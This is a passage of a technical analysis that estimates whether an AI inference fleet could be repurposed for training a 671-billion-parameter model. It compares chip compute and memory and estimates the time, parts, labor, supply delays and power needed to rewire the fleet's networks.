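The good result at 16:1 does not carry over to a single job that fills the cluster. MonkeyTree, the system from Zabreyko and colleagues, requires at least twice as many uplinks per rack as a job has rings. In the 144-pod example, the job has 72 rings because each of a rack's 72 chips exchanges its own part of the gradient, but 7:1 oversubscription leaves the equivalent of only about ten uplinks per rack. Rearranging the work cannot help, because every rack already belongs to the same job. MonkeyTree also cannot guarantee that the network will be free of congestion when traffic between experts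 dominates.

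## When do the chips limit training before the network does?

A perfect network would remove every delay calculated so far, and training speed would then depend on how fast the chips do arithmetic. Training would also need enough memory, software for the backward pass, and storage that can deliver data and save copies of the model quickly.

### Arithmetic at each precision

A chip multiplies faster when it uses fewer bits per number. Makers of serving chips often advertise 4-bit rates, since a finished model can often tolerate coarse rounding. But Ibarra and colleagues report that even in serving, models on NVIDIA GPUs lose some quality at 4 bits compared with 8 bits.

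Training tolerates less rounding than inference because each step changes each parameter only slightly. At 8 bits, most changes would be smaller than the gap between neighboring values and would be lost to rounding. Developers therefore keep a 32-bit master copy of the parameters for the updates, as StorageReview explains, and use fewer bits only for the large multiplications. Sixteen bits is the cautious choice for these multiplications.

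The table compares chips by memory and by peak rate in PFLOP/s. The last two columns are for 10,368 chips with the earlier example's model and batch, 40% utilization and 16-bit multiplications. "Days" is the time to process 15 trillion tokens over a perfect network. "Break-even bandwidth" is the bandwidth per chip at which the exchange takes as long as the computation, if the chips are in pods of 72. The chips, rather than the network, limit training when each chip has more bandwidth than this.

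| Chip | Memory | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Days | Break-even bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 0.99 | 1.98 | None | 9.4 | 91 Gb/s |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 186 GB | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 3.7 | 230 Gb/s |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 278 GB | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 3.7 | 230 Gb/s |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2.5 | 5 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 230 Gb/s |
| Google Ironwood | 192 GB | About 2.3 | 4.6 | None | 4.0 | 210 Gb/s |
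| Google TPU 8t | 216 GB | About 3.2 | About 6.3 | 12.6 | 3.0 | 290 Gb/s |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | About 2.5 | About 5 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 230 Gb/s |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 216 GB | 1.3 | 5 | 10.1 | 7.4 | 120 Gb/s |
| NVIDIA L4 | 24 GB | 0.12 | 0.24 (integers) | None | 77 | 11 Gb/s |

The rates for the L4, a small card for ordinary servers, come from *DEEP-GAP* (2026). The rates for the other NVIDIA and AMD chips come from SemiAnalysis. The GB200's 2.5 PFLOP/s is higher than the 2.25 PFLOP/s in the earlier example, so the computation takes 1.28 s per step instead of 1.43 s.

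The rates marked "about" are estimates. Gupta and Mugazambi give only 4-bit rates for the two TPU 8 chips, but they say that using 4 bits doubles the throughput of the TPU 8t's matrix unit. The table assumes the same for the TPU 8i, and that both chips run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, as NVIDIA's chips do. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* describes a TPU 8i pod's 11.6 exaflops as 8-bit performance. Divided among 1,152 chips, that is 10.1 PFLOP/s per chip, which matches Google's 4-bit figure, so the 8-bit label is probably a mistake.

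On these estimates, the TPU 8i has 80% of the TPU 8t's arithmetic rate. A training run that takes 30 days on the 8t would take about 37 days on the 8i, which is hardly an obstacle for a company that already owns the chips.

According to Dighe and Levin, Maia 200's 4-bit rate is eight times its 16-bit rate, whereas a GB200's is four times. The two chips are equally fast at 4 bits, so Maia 200 is half as fast at 16 bits. Maia 200's matrix unit mainly handles 4- to 8-bit numbers, and a separate vector processor supports the wider formats.

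This disadvantage shrinks if the developer trains at lower precision, as DeepSeek did when it used 8 bits for most of V3's matrix multiplications. If a tenth of the operations stay at 16 bits and the rest use 8, Maia 200 averages 3.9 PFLOP/s and a GB200 averages 4.5, a difference of only 15%. If the rest use 4 bits instead, the difference is 23%, because the 16-bit operations take up a larger share of the time.

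*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measured how much faster training runs at 4 bits than at 16 on GB200 GPUs. Training at 16 bits processed 18,812 tokens per second per GPU and reached 44% of the chip's peak rate. NVIDIA's own 4-bit software processed 27,622, and the paper's fastest custom method processed 37,877. The chip's peak rate is four times as high at 4 bits, but training was only 1.5 to 2 times as fast, partly because the model's final layer stayed at 16 bits. These speeds are medians over steps 40 to 100 of each run, and they don't measure the quality of a fully trained model.

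Faster arithmetic also makes the network the limit sooner. If 4-bit training doubled the speed of the example, each step would need 0.64 s for computation but still 0.74 s for the exchange. On the newest GPUs, the two times are nearly equal even at 8 bits. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) cites an NVIDIA specification from June 2026 that lists Rubin at 17.5 PFLOP/s at 8 bits, 3.5 times the GB200's rate. At 40% utilization, the computation would take 0.18 s. The exchange would take 0.19 s, even with Rubin's scale-out bandwidth of 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, four times the GB200's.

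An old or slow chip can therefore appear well connected because it computes slowly. The L4 needs only 11 Gb/s for the network to keep up with its computation, but 10,368 L4s would take 77 days to do what the same number of GB200s could do in four.

### Memory for a training run

A serving machine has to hold the model's parameters and its users' KV caches. Training with AdamW usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter:

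| Data | Bytes per parameter | For 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters for the multiplications, 16-bit | 2 | 1.3 TB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 1.3 TB |
| Master copy of the parameters, 32-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| AdamW's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 5.4 TB |
| Total | 16 | 10.7 TB |

The running averages record the recent size and direction of each parameter's gradient, and AdamW uses them to scale the next update.

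| Machine | Total memory | Needed for 10.7 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100 GPUs | 0.64 TB | 17 servers |
| Server with 8 B200 GPUs | 1.44 TB | 8 servers |
| Server with 8 MI355X GPUs | 2.3 TB | 5 servers |
| GB200 rack, 72 GPUs | 13.4 TB | 80% of a rack |
| GB300 rack, 72 GPUs | 20.0 TB | 54% of a rack |
| TPU 8i pod, 1,024 active chips | 295 TB | 4% of a pod |

At 8 bits per parameter, the trained model takes up 0.67 TB. A single B200 server could serve it with 0.77 TB left for caches, but training it would take eight of these servers. In a fleet of eight-GPU servers, memory can therefore prevent a pod from training the model it serves.

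The TPU 8i does not have this problem. Although it is built for inference, its memory is better for training than the TPU 8t's, with a third more capacity and 1.3 times the bandwidth. ServeTheHome reports that Google explained the higher bandwidth at Hot Chips by saying that inference needs more of it per unit of computing power.

An owner of smaller machines can reduce the 10.7 TB in several ways. Muon keeps one running average instead of two, which saves nearly 4 bytes per parameter and brings the total to about 8 TB. Pods that train by data parallelism can also split the work of updating the parameters, as NVIDIA's training software does. Each of 144 pods then keeps the master copy and running averages for only 1/144 of the parameters, or 56 GB, which reduces each pod's total from 10.7 TB to 2.7 TB. This adds no traffic in the example, because the pods send updated parameters instead of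 summed gradients.

A pipeline reduces the memory requirement further. With 16 stages, each pod needs 0.67 TB if it shares nothing with other pods. With sharing, it needs about 0.17 TB plus a small fraction of the rest, which fits in an eight-GPU H100 server. Memory per server therefore need not stop a run if the owner can accept the pipeline's idle time.

### Intermediate results

The backward pass reuses activations from the forward pass, so the chips must store or recompute them. If the software saves only the input to each of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers at 16 bits, each token takes 61 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or 0.87 MB. A pod's 417,000 tokens would then need 0.36 TB.

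But each layer produces many more numbers than it receives. If storing all of them took 20 times as much space, the same tokens would need 7.3 TB, and a GB200 rack has only 2.7 TB left after the 10.7 TB for parameters, gradients and optimizer data.

The operator can process the tokens in three portions that fit in memory one at a time, but this leaves less time to overlap the gradient exchange with computation. Instead, the chips can recompute the missing activations during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them repeats the forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, so the computation takes a third longer. Developers often recompute only part of the model. In the GB200 tests, the 16-bit run recomputed every eighth block of layers and the 4-bit runs recomputed every 32nd.

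Insufficient memory therefore often slows a run instead of stopping it. Recomputation also gives the network more time to finish its exchange, but only because the chips are doing extra work.

### Software for the backward pass

Serving uses only the forward pass. Training also needs a derivative for every operation, an optimizer, and code that combines gradients and recovers from failures. PyTorch and JAX, two widely used programming frameworks, work out the derivatives of standard operations automatically. But serving software replaces many standard operations with hand-tuned routines, called kernels, that often have no backward version for computing derivatives. Engineers must then write one or return to the slower standard operation.

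Owners of general GPUs, and of chips sold for both training and inference, can use existing training software. Google Cloud documents the Trillium TPU for training, fine-tuning and serving, and the chip provides 0.92 PFLOP/s at 16 bits. NAND Research describes Amazon's Trainium3 as a single design for both training and inference.

The TPU 8i is also well supported. Vahdat lists MaxText, Google's reference program for training language models, among the software for both TPU 8 chips. Google Cloud markets the TPU 8i for post-training as well as inference. Post-training adjusts the parameters of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, so it also requires a backward pass.

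The TPU 8i lacks the TPU 8t's SparseCores, which handle irregular data movement such as sorting tokens by expert. Ibarra and colleagues report that Google raised serving throughput on Ironwood, which has SparseCores, by 4% to 14% when it moved one type of exchange to them. The TPU 8i has a different unit for summing data across chips, so the lack of SparseCores could reduce its training throughput by more or less than this.

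The evidence for Maia 200 is weaker. Microsoft's *Maia 200* lists serving, synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning as the chip's uses. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating many answers and updating the model, and a company can do the updates on other chips, so this use doesn't establish that Maia 200 can run a backward pass. However, Dighe and Levin describe PyTorch support, tools for writing kernels and a library for exchanging data between chips, and the vector processor can handle 16- and 32-bit numbers. Microsoft could probably build training software for Maia 200, but outsiders can't assume it has.

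Google and its partners spent hundreds of engineering hours tuning the serving software for one model on Ironwood, Ibarra and colleagues report. Much of the difficulty came from fitting the model to the hardware. Ironwood's matrix unit is a grid of 256 × 256 cells, and the compiler fills unused cells with zeros. Llama 3 8B has attention heads 128 numbers wide, so its attention multiplications can use at most half of the grid. Heads 64 wide would limit them to a quarter. Engineers therefore have to achieve the 40% utilization in the tables separately for each combination of model and chip.

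### Training data and saved copies

Text puts little load on storage. At four bytes per token, a batch of 60 million tokens is 240 MB, and all 144 racks together would read less than 0.2 GB per second. The full 15 trillion tokens take up 60 TB. Images and video need far more. Google designed the TPU 8t's direct connection to storage for datasets of around a hundred petabytes, according to Gupta and Mugazambi.

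Saving the model is more demanding. A training program regularly writes a checkpoint, a copy from which it can restart after a failure. The master copy and AdamW's averages take 12 bytes per parameter, or 8 TB for the example. StorageReview puts the aggregate rate of Google's storage for the TPU 8t at 10 TB/s, enough to save 8 TB in 0.8 s. A storage system writing at 100 GB/s would need 80 s. Serving machines rarely write parameters, so their owner may have had no reason to buy storage that writes quickly.

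If training stops during each save, frequent checkpoints waste time, while infrequent ones mean that more work is lost after a failure. The standard approximation for the best compromise is

**interval between checkpoints ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)**

If a failure occurs every three hours and each checkpoint takes 80 s to save, the best interval between checkpoints is 22 minutes. Saving then takes about 6% of the time, and repeating lost work takes another 6%. If each save takes 0.8 s, the best interval is about two minutes and the total loss is 1.2%. Vahdat gives a target of over 97% productive time for the TPU 8t, which would be impossible with the 80 s saves because they lead to a loss of about 12%.

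A program can avoid most of this loss by copying the data into the servers' ordinary memory and writing it to storage while training continues. Slow storage is therefore inconvenient but doesn't prevent training, and an owner can upgrade it without changing the accelerators.

### Cards on PCIe and chips with on-chip memory

Many serving GPUs are cards that communicate through PCIe, a general-purpose connection inside a server. The RTX PRO 6000, one such card, has 96 GB of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, it could train a model with fewer than 6 billion parameters, but it can serve one with about 40 billion. Training the 671-billion-parameter model would take 112 of these cards, or 448 of the smaller L4.

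For a large model, the first limit is the cards' memory. Splitting the model across more cards would relieve this limit, but the cards would then have to exchange data constantly, and the connections inside the server would become the bottleneck. A fast PCIe connection carries about 64 gigabytes per second each way, a fourteenth of a GB200's NVLink bandwidth.

Some accelerators keep a model's parameters mainly in memory on the chip itself. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that this saves energy, because reading 64 bits from separate memory takes roughly a thousand times as much energy as one arithmetic operation. But on-chip memory is small. The first chip from Groq, which sells inference hardware, has 230 MB and a 16-bit rate of 0.19 PFLOP/s. Holding 10.7 TB would take about 47,000 of these chips, and Groq does not offer them for training.

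The Cerebras WSE-3 is a single chip the size of a silicon wafer, with 44 GB of on-chip memory. Cerebras supports training on it. The 44 GB does not limit the size of the model, because the parameters can stay in external memory units that send them to the wafer one layer at a time. Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOP/s per wafer, which may not be comparable with the rates in the table because the chip can skip multiplications by zero.

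### Chips of different generations

A large serving fleet often contains several generations of chips, and a synchronous job that gives them equal work runs at the speed of the slowest chips. Suppose a company has 5,184 GB200 GPUs and adds the same number of H100s. If every chip processes the same number of tokens, the GB200s are idle 60% of the time, and the combined job runs at 79% of the speed the GB200s would reach alone.

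The company can avoid this by giving each H100 about 40% as many tokens as a GB200. All the chips then finish together, and the job runs 1.4 times as fast as on the GB200s alone. The software must weight each pod's gradient by its number of tokens, or the text processed on the older chips would count for too much. In a pipeline, the company could instead give the faster pods more layers.

Mixing chip types has drawbacks even when the work is divided well. In data parallelism, a pod of 72 H100s sends as much gradient data as a pod of 72 GB200s but does only 40% as much computation, so older pods use the network less efficiently. They also have less memory. Neither the H100 nor Ironwood has native 4-bit arithmetic, so a mixed job would have to use a wider format everywhere or combine gradients with different rounding errors.

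Combining chips from different makers is even harder. TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs use different kernels and different software for exchanging data, so someone would have to write and test software to connect the two systems. A company with enough chips of one kind would have little reason to do this.

### The first limit for each machine

The table assumes a perfect network between machines and a model of 671 billion parameters.

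| Machine | Does the maker support training? | First limit |
|---|---|---|
| GB200, GB300 and Rubin racks | Yes | Arithmetic |
| Eight-GPU servers (H100, B200, MI355X) | Yes | Memory per server, unless several servers share the model |
| Google Ironwood | Yes | Arithmetic |
| Google TPU 8i | Yes, with an emphasis on post-training | Arithmetic, at about 80% of the TPU 8t's rate |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Not established | Backward-pass software, then 16-bit arithmetic |
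| PCIe cards (L4, RTX PRO 6000) | Yes, for smaller models | Memory per card, then the connections inside the server |
| Groq's first chip | No | On-chip memory |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Yes | Arithmetic, if external memory supplies the parameters fast enough |

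## How quickly can a serving fleet be rewired for training?

An owner whose racks have low-bandwidth links can try to upgrade the network. This may take less than an hour or more than a year, depending mainly on what the building already contains. The table gives rough times for the earlier example of 144 racks with 72 chips each, assuming a crew of 20 technicians.

| Already installed | Work needed | Time with all parts in stock | Time if the owner must order parts |
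|---|---|---|---|
| A full scale-out network that serving hardly uses | New settings, new software, tests | Seconds for the settings, up to a few days with tests | No parts needed |
| Fibers that run through optical circuit switches | New light paths, new software, tests | Seconds for the light paths, up to a few days with tests | No parts needed |
| A scale-out port for every chip, but too few switches above | More switches and more links between them | Three to six weeks | 6 to 18 months |
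| No scale-out ports | Network cards, switches and all links | One to three months | 6 to 18 months or more |

### Bandwidth that software can release

Some serving racks already have a training-grade network, as at CoreWeave. The operator may have capped the traffic between them, or separated them so that one customer's machines can't reach another's. Software can undo both. The change to training then has four steps:

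1. The operator stops sending new requests to the racks and lets them finish their current answers. An answer of 10,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second takes 100 seconds.
2. Control software changes the rate limits, permissions and routes on the switches, which takes seconds.
3. The racks load the training program and its data. Reading an 8 TB checkpoint from storage that delivers 100 GB/s takes 80 seconds.
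4. The operator runs test exchanges and then a trial job.

If nothing goes wrong, the change can take less than an hour. But serving may never have used the links at full speed, so a dirty connector or a badly seated cable can go unnoticed until the first large gradient exchange. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's training cluster in New Albany, Ohio, and notes that a problem on a single host can slow or stop an entire job. The runs it reports were interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, which would be every 4.5 hours on 10,368 GPUs. An operator who wanted to see ten interruptions before trusting a cluster of that size would need about two days if it was as reliable as Meta's.

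### What optical circuit switches can and cannot do

Google's optical circuit switches redirect light with tiny mirrors that turn within milliseconds. The equipment at both ends must then lock onto the new signal, and software must update the routes, so the new link takes somewhat longer to become usable.

Google's TPU v4 pods, which the company described in 2023, let an operator change how blocks of chips are connected without touching a cable. Each block has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 chips. Each of its six faces has 16 links, and all 96 lead to optical switches. The switches can connect opposite faces of the same block, which makes it a small torus, or connect its faces to other blocks. An operator can therefore run 64 separate blocks for serving and later join them into one torus of 4,096 chips. The operator can also use another block in place of one with a broken machine.

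An optical circuit switch has three main limits. It connects each port to only one other port at a time, whereas a packet switch can send successive packets from one port to different destinations. It adds no bandwidth, so a block with 96 links still has 96 after any rearrangement. It also can connect only the fibers that end at its ports. A TPU v4 pod needs two ports per block on each optical switch, or 128 for 64 blocks, so a much larger pod would need bigger switches or another layer of them.

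Google also uses these switches in Jupiter, its general data-center network. *FastReChain* (2025), a paper on scheduling network routes, mentions that Google placed them between the spine and the blocks of machines to make rewiring fast and reliable. Google later removed the spine and connected the blocks to each other through the optical switches.

Suppose a network of this second kind has 33 blocks with 512 uplinks each, spread evenly, so that every pair of blocks shares 16 links. A training job on four of the blocks could use only 48 of each block's uplinks for direct traffic to the other three. The operator could turn mirrors to raise the number of links between each pair of these four blocks from 16 to about 170. The real gain would be smaller, because the four blocks could already send traffic to one another through other blocks. The other 29 blocks would also lose their direct links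 to these four. If the machines in a block can send twice as much data as its 512 uplinks can carry, the network would still be oversubscribed at 2:1.

### The parts for a new network

A non-blocking two-layer network of 144-port switches can join at most 10,368 endpoints, exactly the number of chips in the example. Each first-layer switch uses 72 ports for chips and 72 for the second layer.

| Part | Calculation | Number |
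|---|---|---|
| First-layer switches | 10,368 ÷ 72 | 144 |
| Second-layer switches | 10,368 ÷ 144 | 72 |
| Links from chips to switches | One per chip | 10,368 |
| Links between switches | 144 × 72 | 10,368 |
| All links | 10,368 + 10,368 | 20,736 |
| Optical transceivers | Two per link | Up to 41,472 |

A transceiver converts electrical signals to light and back, so an optical link needs one at each end. The true number of transceivers may be lower, because short links can use copper and some transceivers serve two ports. The links would cost about $41 million at the $2,000 per optical cable that Feng and colleagues assumed.

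The switch ports run at 800 Gb/s, twice the speed of the network cards in the example. If two cards shared each port, the owner would need half as many switches but still one connection per chip.

The labor estimate assumes ten minutes per link, which covers laying a ready-made cable and cleaning, plugging in, and labeling both ends. Long routes through crowded cable trays would take longer.

| Time per link | Total labor | Time for 20 technicians working eight hours a day |
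|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,728 hours | 11 working days |
| 10 minutes | 3,456 hours | 22 working days |
| 30 minutes | 10,368 hours | 65 working days |

Mounting 216 switches at four hours each would add about five days. A larger crew working around the clock could finish much sooner, as long as the technicians did not get in each other's way.

Someone must also decide where each switch and fiber goes. Meta's *Physical Network Design at Scale* (2026) explains that a data center may have thousands of possible rack positions and millions of fiber strands, and that engineers traditionally worked out the layout by hand. Meta has automated this work. An owner without such software might need several weeks to plan the layout, but could do it while waiting for parts.

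### Ports with too few switches above them

Suppose each chip already has a 400 Gb/s port, but the network is oversubscribed at about 7:1. The amount of rewiring depends on whether the first-layer switches have free ports. If each switch connects 72 chips and has 10 uplinks, 62 ports are free, and the owner only needs to add second-layer switches and links. If each switch instead connects 126 chips and has 18 uplinks, all 144 ports are in use. The owner must also buy more first-layer switches and move more than 4,000 chips to them.

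The owner may not need a non-blocking network, either. In the example, the gradient exchange takes no longer than the computation once a rack can send 1.87 TB/s, or 52% of its full rate. That would take 38 uplinks per first-layer switch instead of 72.

| Starting point and goal | New switches | Links to add or move | Cabling time at 10 minutes per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free ports, 53% of full bandwidth | 28 | 4,000 | 4 working days |
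| Free ports, full bandwidth | 62 | 8,900 | 9 working days |
| No free ports, full bandwidth | About 120 | 13,300 | 14 working days |

The first row is enough only if the exchange overlaps almost completely with computation, so a careful owner would add more. Still, going from 7:1 to 2:1 removes most of the loss and takes less than half as much cabling as going to a non-blocking network.

### Expanding a network while it carries traffic

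*Minimal Rewiring* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how Google enlarges its data-center networks without shutting them down. The links between the blocks of machines and the spine run through patch panels, which are boards of fiber sockets grouped in one area. Long bundles of fiber stay connected to the front of the panels. Technicians change the network by moving short fibers on the back, so they don't have to pull long cables across the building.

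They do this in stages, each with the same sequence of steps:

1. Software drains some of the links, meaning that it redirects their traffic and confirms that they are empty.
2. Technicians move the short fibers.
3. Software compares the new wiring with the plan and measures the error rate of every new link.
4. Technicians repair faulty links, software repeats the check, and the links go back into use.

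Rewiring a network in *C* equal stages leaves about 1 − 1/*C* of its capacity available during the work, so keeping 90% requires ten stages. Google's older method moved every short fiber in each expansion, usually in four stages.

To move fewer fibers, Zhao and colleagues expressed the rewiring problem as an integer linear program, which searches for whole numbers that minimize one quantity while satisfying a set of conditions. Their program minimizes the number of existing links that technicians must disconnect. The conditions spread the links evenly, so that the enlarged network has high capacity even after part of the spine fails.

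The exact calculation was too slow for large networks, failing to finish within three hours in 68% of 4,500 test cases. The researchers therefore grouped similar blocks, which speeds up the search but can lead to more rewiring. Their final system runs several versions at once and picks the best result after three hours.

The test cases were two possible expansions of each of 2,250 synthetic networks resembling Google's own. In about 99% of them, technicians would have to disconnect less than a quarter of the links, and the median share was below 5%. The average number of stages fell from 4 to 1.29, while the network kept at least 70% of its capacity. In one large example, adding a block to a network with 28,056 links required moving 6,063 of them in two stages. At ten minutes per link, 20 technicians would need 6 working days instead of 29. Moving a short fiber on a panel should take less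 than ten minutes, so both figures are probably too high.

One of the two expansions resembles the case of too few switches above the ports. Google often leaves some of a block's uplinks without transceivers at first, because transceivers are expensive and a new block needs little bandwidth. The test doubled the uplinks of two such blocks, from 256 to 512 each. For 82% of the networks, this required disconnecting less than a fifth of the existing links.

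Converting a serving fleet would mean upgrading all the blocks, so the share of links to move could be much larger. But if users reach the racks through the front-end network and the scale-out network is almost idle, technicians can take the whole scale-out network out of service and rewire it in one stage instead of several. The method also depends on patch panels, which a fleet built from isolated racks may lack.

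### Servers with no scale-out ports

Here the owner needs the full list of parts, plus a network card for each chip. The example's 144 racks contain 2,592 trays with four GPUs each. Technicians must shut down each tray, slide it out, install the cards, restart it and update its software. At one hour per tray, 20 technicians need 16 working days. Installing the switches and links as well brings the total to about 6,900 hours of labor, or 43 working days for the same crew.

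Network cards can be added only if the server trays have free slots, enough cooling and spare data connections between the slots and the GPUs. Otherwise the owner must replace whole trays or servers, which is closer to buying a new cluster. Microsoft's Maia 200 differs because its network card is part of the chip. Microsoft could join several groups of 6,144 chips by adding switches above the existing two tiers, if those tiers have spare ports.

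### Testing

Operators need to check the error rate of new links. If a link carries 3/*p* bits without an error, the operator can be 95% sure that its error rate is below *p*. To show a rate below one in 10¹⁵ after error correction, a link must carry 3 × 10¹⁵ bits without an error, which takes about an hour at 800 Gb/s. Operators can test all the links at the same time.

Repairs take longer. If 1% of the 20,736 links were faulty and each took an hour to find and fix, the work would take about 207 labor hours, or about 10 hours for 20 technicians. Some faults appear only when the equipment heats up or when all chips send data at once. A week or two for link tests, repairs and trial jobs therefore seems reasonable for a new network.

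### Delivery times

In 2026, the parts can take far longer to arrive than to install. Desmond (2026), in *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here's how to cope*, reports that companies used to waiting 30 to 45 days for equipment now wait 6, 12 or even 18 months. The main cause is a shortage of memory chips, which network switches also need. An analyst Desmond quotes says the delays affect buyers with 1,000 servers as well as those with 10,000.

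Optical parts are also scarce. EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) cites a November report by the network operator RETN. Equipment that used to arrive in roughly three months now usually takes 12 to 15 months, and a few orders take a year and a half or more. RETN buys equipment for long-distance networks, so its figures may not apply to short links inside a building, though both kinds of link depend on some of the same materials.

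One of these is indium phosphide, a semiconductor used to make lasers. James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, reports that the head of the laser maker Lumentum said in July that its supply was about 30% below customers' needs. In late November, Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, still described the material as tightly constrained. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *GPU ещё можно заказать. Оптику для дата-центров уже расписали до 2029 года*, says that customers have booked data-center optics until 2029, while GPUs are still available to order.

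Fiber cable can take up to a year to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber*. In the United States, a proposed ban on new Chinese transceivers may add to the delays. Li (2026) warns in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* that the ban could take effect before Western factories can make enough replacements, leaving finished GPUs without a network.

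The supply of switches shows some signs of improvement. Cooney (2026) reports in *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues* that supply pressures on the switch maker Arista eased in August. Shortages in the general market also affect the largest cloud companies less, because they order years ahead and can move parts between projects.

For the 144 racks without scale-out ports, the steps compare as follows:

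| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Delivery of switches and optics | 6 to 18 months |
| Installing network cards | 16 working days |
| Mounting switches | 5 working days |
| Connecting 20,736 links | 22 working days |
| Tests and repairs | 1 to 2 weeks |

Delivery is the slowest step for an owner who starts without parts, but a company that is building other clusters may not face this delay, because it can divert parts from them. Meta plans to expand Prometheus, its New Albany cluster, to about a million GPUs. With four transceivers per GPU, as in the example, it would need about four million transceivers, a hundred times as many as the 144 racks need. Diverting 1% of them would delay a small part of the new cluster and let Meta begin rewiring the serving racks at once.

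### Joining existing clusters from above

An owner with several well-connected clusters can join them by adding a layer of switches above the existing networks, leaving the cables inside each cluster in place.

Meta does this at Prometheus with a layer it calls backend aggregation, a "super spine" of Ethernet switches that connects the spines of networks in different buildings and regions (Meta, 2026). The layer joins two kinds of network that Meta had already developed. Oversubscription between a building's network and this layer is typically about 4.5:1.

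Connecting existing clusters takes much less cabling than building a new network. Suppose the 144 racks form two clusters of 72, each with a non-blocking network inside. The chips in each cluster can together send 2,074 Tb/s. At 4.5:1 oversubscription, the connection between the clusters needs 461 Tb/s, or 576 links of 800 Gb/s. A new network would need 20,736 links.

The training job can first add up gradients within each cluster, so each cluster sends only one 1.34 TB gradient to the other. This takes 0.02 s over 576 links and would take 0.27 s over 50. Adding the 0.73 s for the exchange inside each cluster brings the 50-link total to 1.0 s, which still fits within the 1.43 s of computation. An owner with suitable fiber between the clusters could therefore join them in days. Joining them helps only if the clusters have good internal networks, because isolated racks would have no spine to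 connect to the new layer.

Operators can also join clusters without oversubscription. Meta (2025) connected four network zones through a second stage of spine switches to make a non-blocking network for about 18,000 GPUs. This requires many more links but lets the operator place a job anywhere, regardless of zone boundaries.

Meta's aggregation layer carries 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions, equivalent to 20,000 to 60,000 links of 800 Gb/s. If 100,000 GPUs in each region shared the connection, each would have 160 to 480 Gb/s, which is close to the scale-out rate in the example. This network was designed to join training clusters, so the figures indicate what is possible between regions, not what a typical serving fleet has.

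Meta connects the aggregation switches of two regions in one of two ways, depending on the size of the sites and the available fiber. It can pair the switches one to one, which is easier to manage but concentrates the effects of a failure, or spread each switch's links over several switches in the other region, which provides more alternative paths.

### What distance adds

Longer distances make it harder to lay fiber, store data in transit and put it back in order. Technicians can run fiber through existing cable trays inside a building, but connecting separate buildings may require permits and trenches. CBINEWS's *AI建设潮推高光网络设备价格，交付周期最长拖到18个月* (2026) reports RETN's advice that developers building outside established data-center areas may need to involve network operators two to five years before a site opens. Near cities, developers usually pay for the fiber themselves, which adds only a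 few percent to the cost of the project. If unused fiber already connects the buildings, the owner needs only switches and transceivers.

The second problem comes from the way many training networks prevent data loss. When a switch is nearly full, it sends a pause message to the sender. Over 10 kilometers, this message takes 50 microseconds to arrive, and data already in the fiber keeps coming for another 50. At 800 Gb/s, the switch therefore needs room for 10 MB per port, compared with 0.1 MB for a 100-meter link. A switch with 432 long links would need 4.3 GB, while ordinary data-center switch chips have on the order of 100 MB shared among all ports. Meta therefore uses switches with large buffers in its aggregation layer, and an owner can't simply connect distant buildings with spare ordinary switches.

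The third problem arises when the network sends packets along many paths at once to avoid congestion. About 2,500 packets of 4 kilobytes can be in transit during a 100-microsecond round trip, and they may arrive out of order. Meta (2025) explained in a talk that limited power often forces it to spread GPUs over long distances, and that the large number of out-of-order packets then requires special transport software. RoCE, a common protocol for training traffic on Ethernet, is designed for packets that arrive in order. Meta (2026) has developed a replacement, MetaRoCE, which accepts packets in any order and tracks the delay and congestion on each path. It does this in the network card, so a serving fleet with unsuitable cards might need new ones.

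### Meta's Flattened Planar Fabric

Meta has also changed how individual GPUs connect to the network. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, describe Meta's new Flattened Planar Fabric as a multiplane network, like OpenAI's, that allows larger clusters with lower latency. ServeTheHome notes that the planes in NVIDIA's version can share hardware, so they don't all need their own switches.

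Meta announced the design with IceCube, a new switch with 128 ports of 800 Gb/s. Splitting each port into four would let two layers of these switches connect 131,072 GPUs instead of 8,192, with each GPU linked to four planes at 200 Gb/s each. Meta's exact layout may differ.

A multiplane network would make a very large conversion possible without a third layer of switches, but it would not necessarily be quicker to install. Every GPU needs a path to every plane, so with four planes the 10,368 GPUs in the example would have 41,472 connections to the first layer. Cables that split at one end can reduce the number of plugs, but the network cards must support the split, and an existing network with one link per GPU needs new cabling.

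### Space, power and cooling

A new network also needs power. If each switch uses 2 kilowatts without its optics and each transceiver uses 15 watts, the 216 switches and 41,472 transceivers would use about 1.05 megawatts. That is 6% of the power used by the 144 GB200 racks, assuming 120 kilowatts per rack. In a building with no spare power, the owner would have to switch off nine racks to run the network.

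Ten switches per rack would fill 22 racks. Three quarters of the transceivers would be in the switches, so each rack would produce about 42 kilowatts of heat, which is a lot for air cooling. Meta cools its new IceCube switches with liquid. A serving hall that already has liquid-cooled GPU racks may be able to extend its pipes to the new switches, but an older air-cooled hall might have to spread the switches over more racks.

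These needs can delay the rewiring even if the owner has all the parts. Adding 1 megawatt to a building with spare electrical capacity is routine. If the local grid connection is full, switching off a few servers to free up power is much quicker than waiting for a larger connection.

### Serving capacity lost during the work

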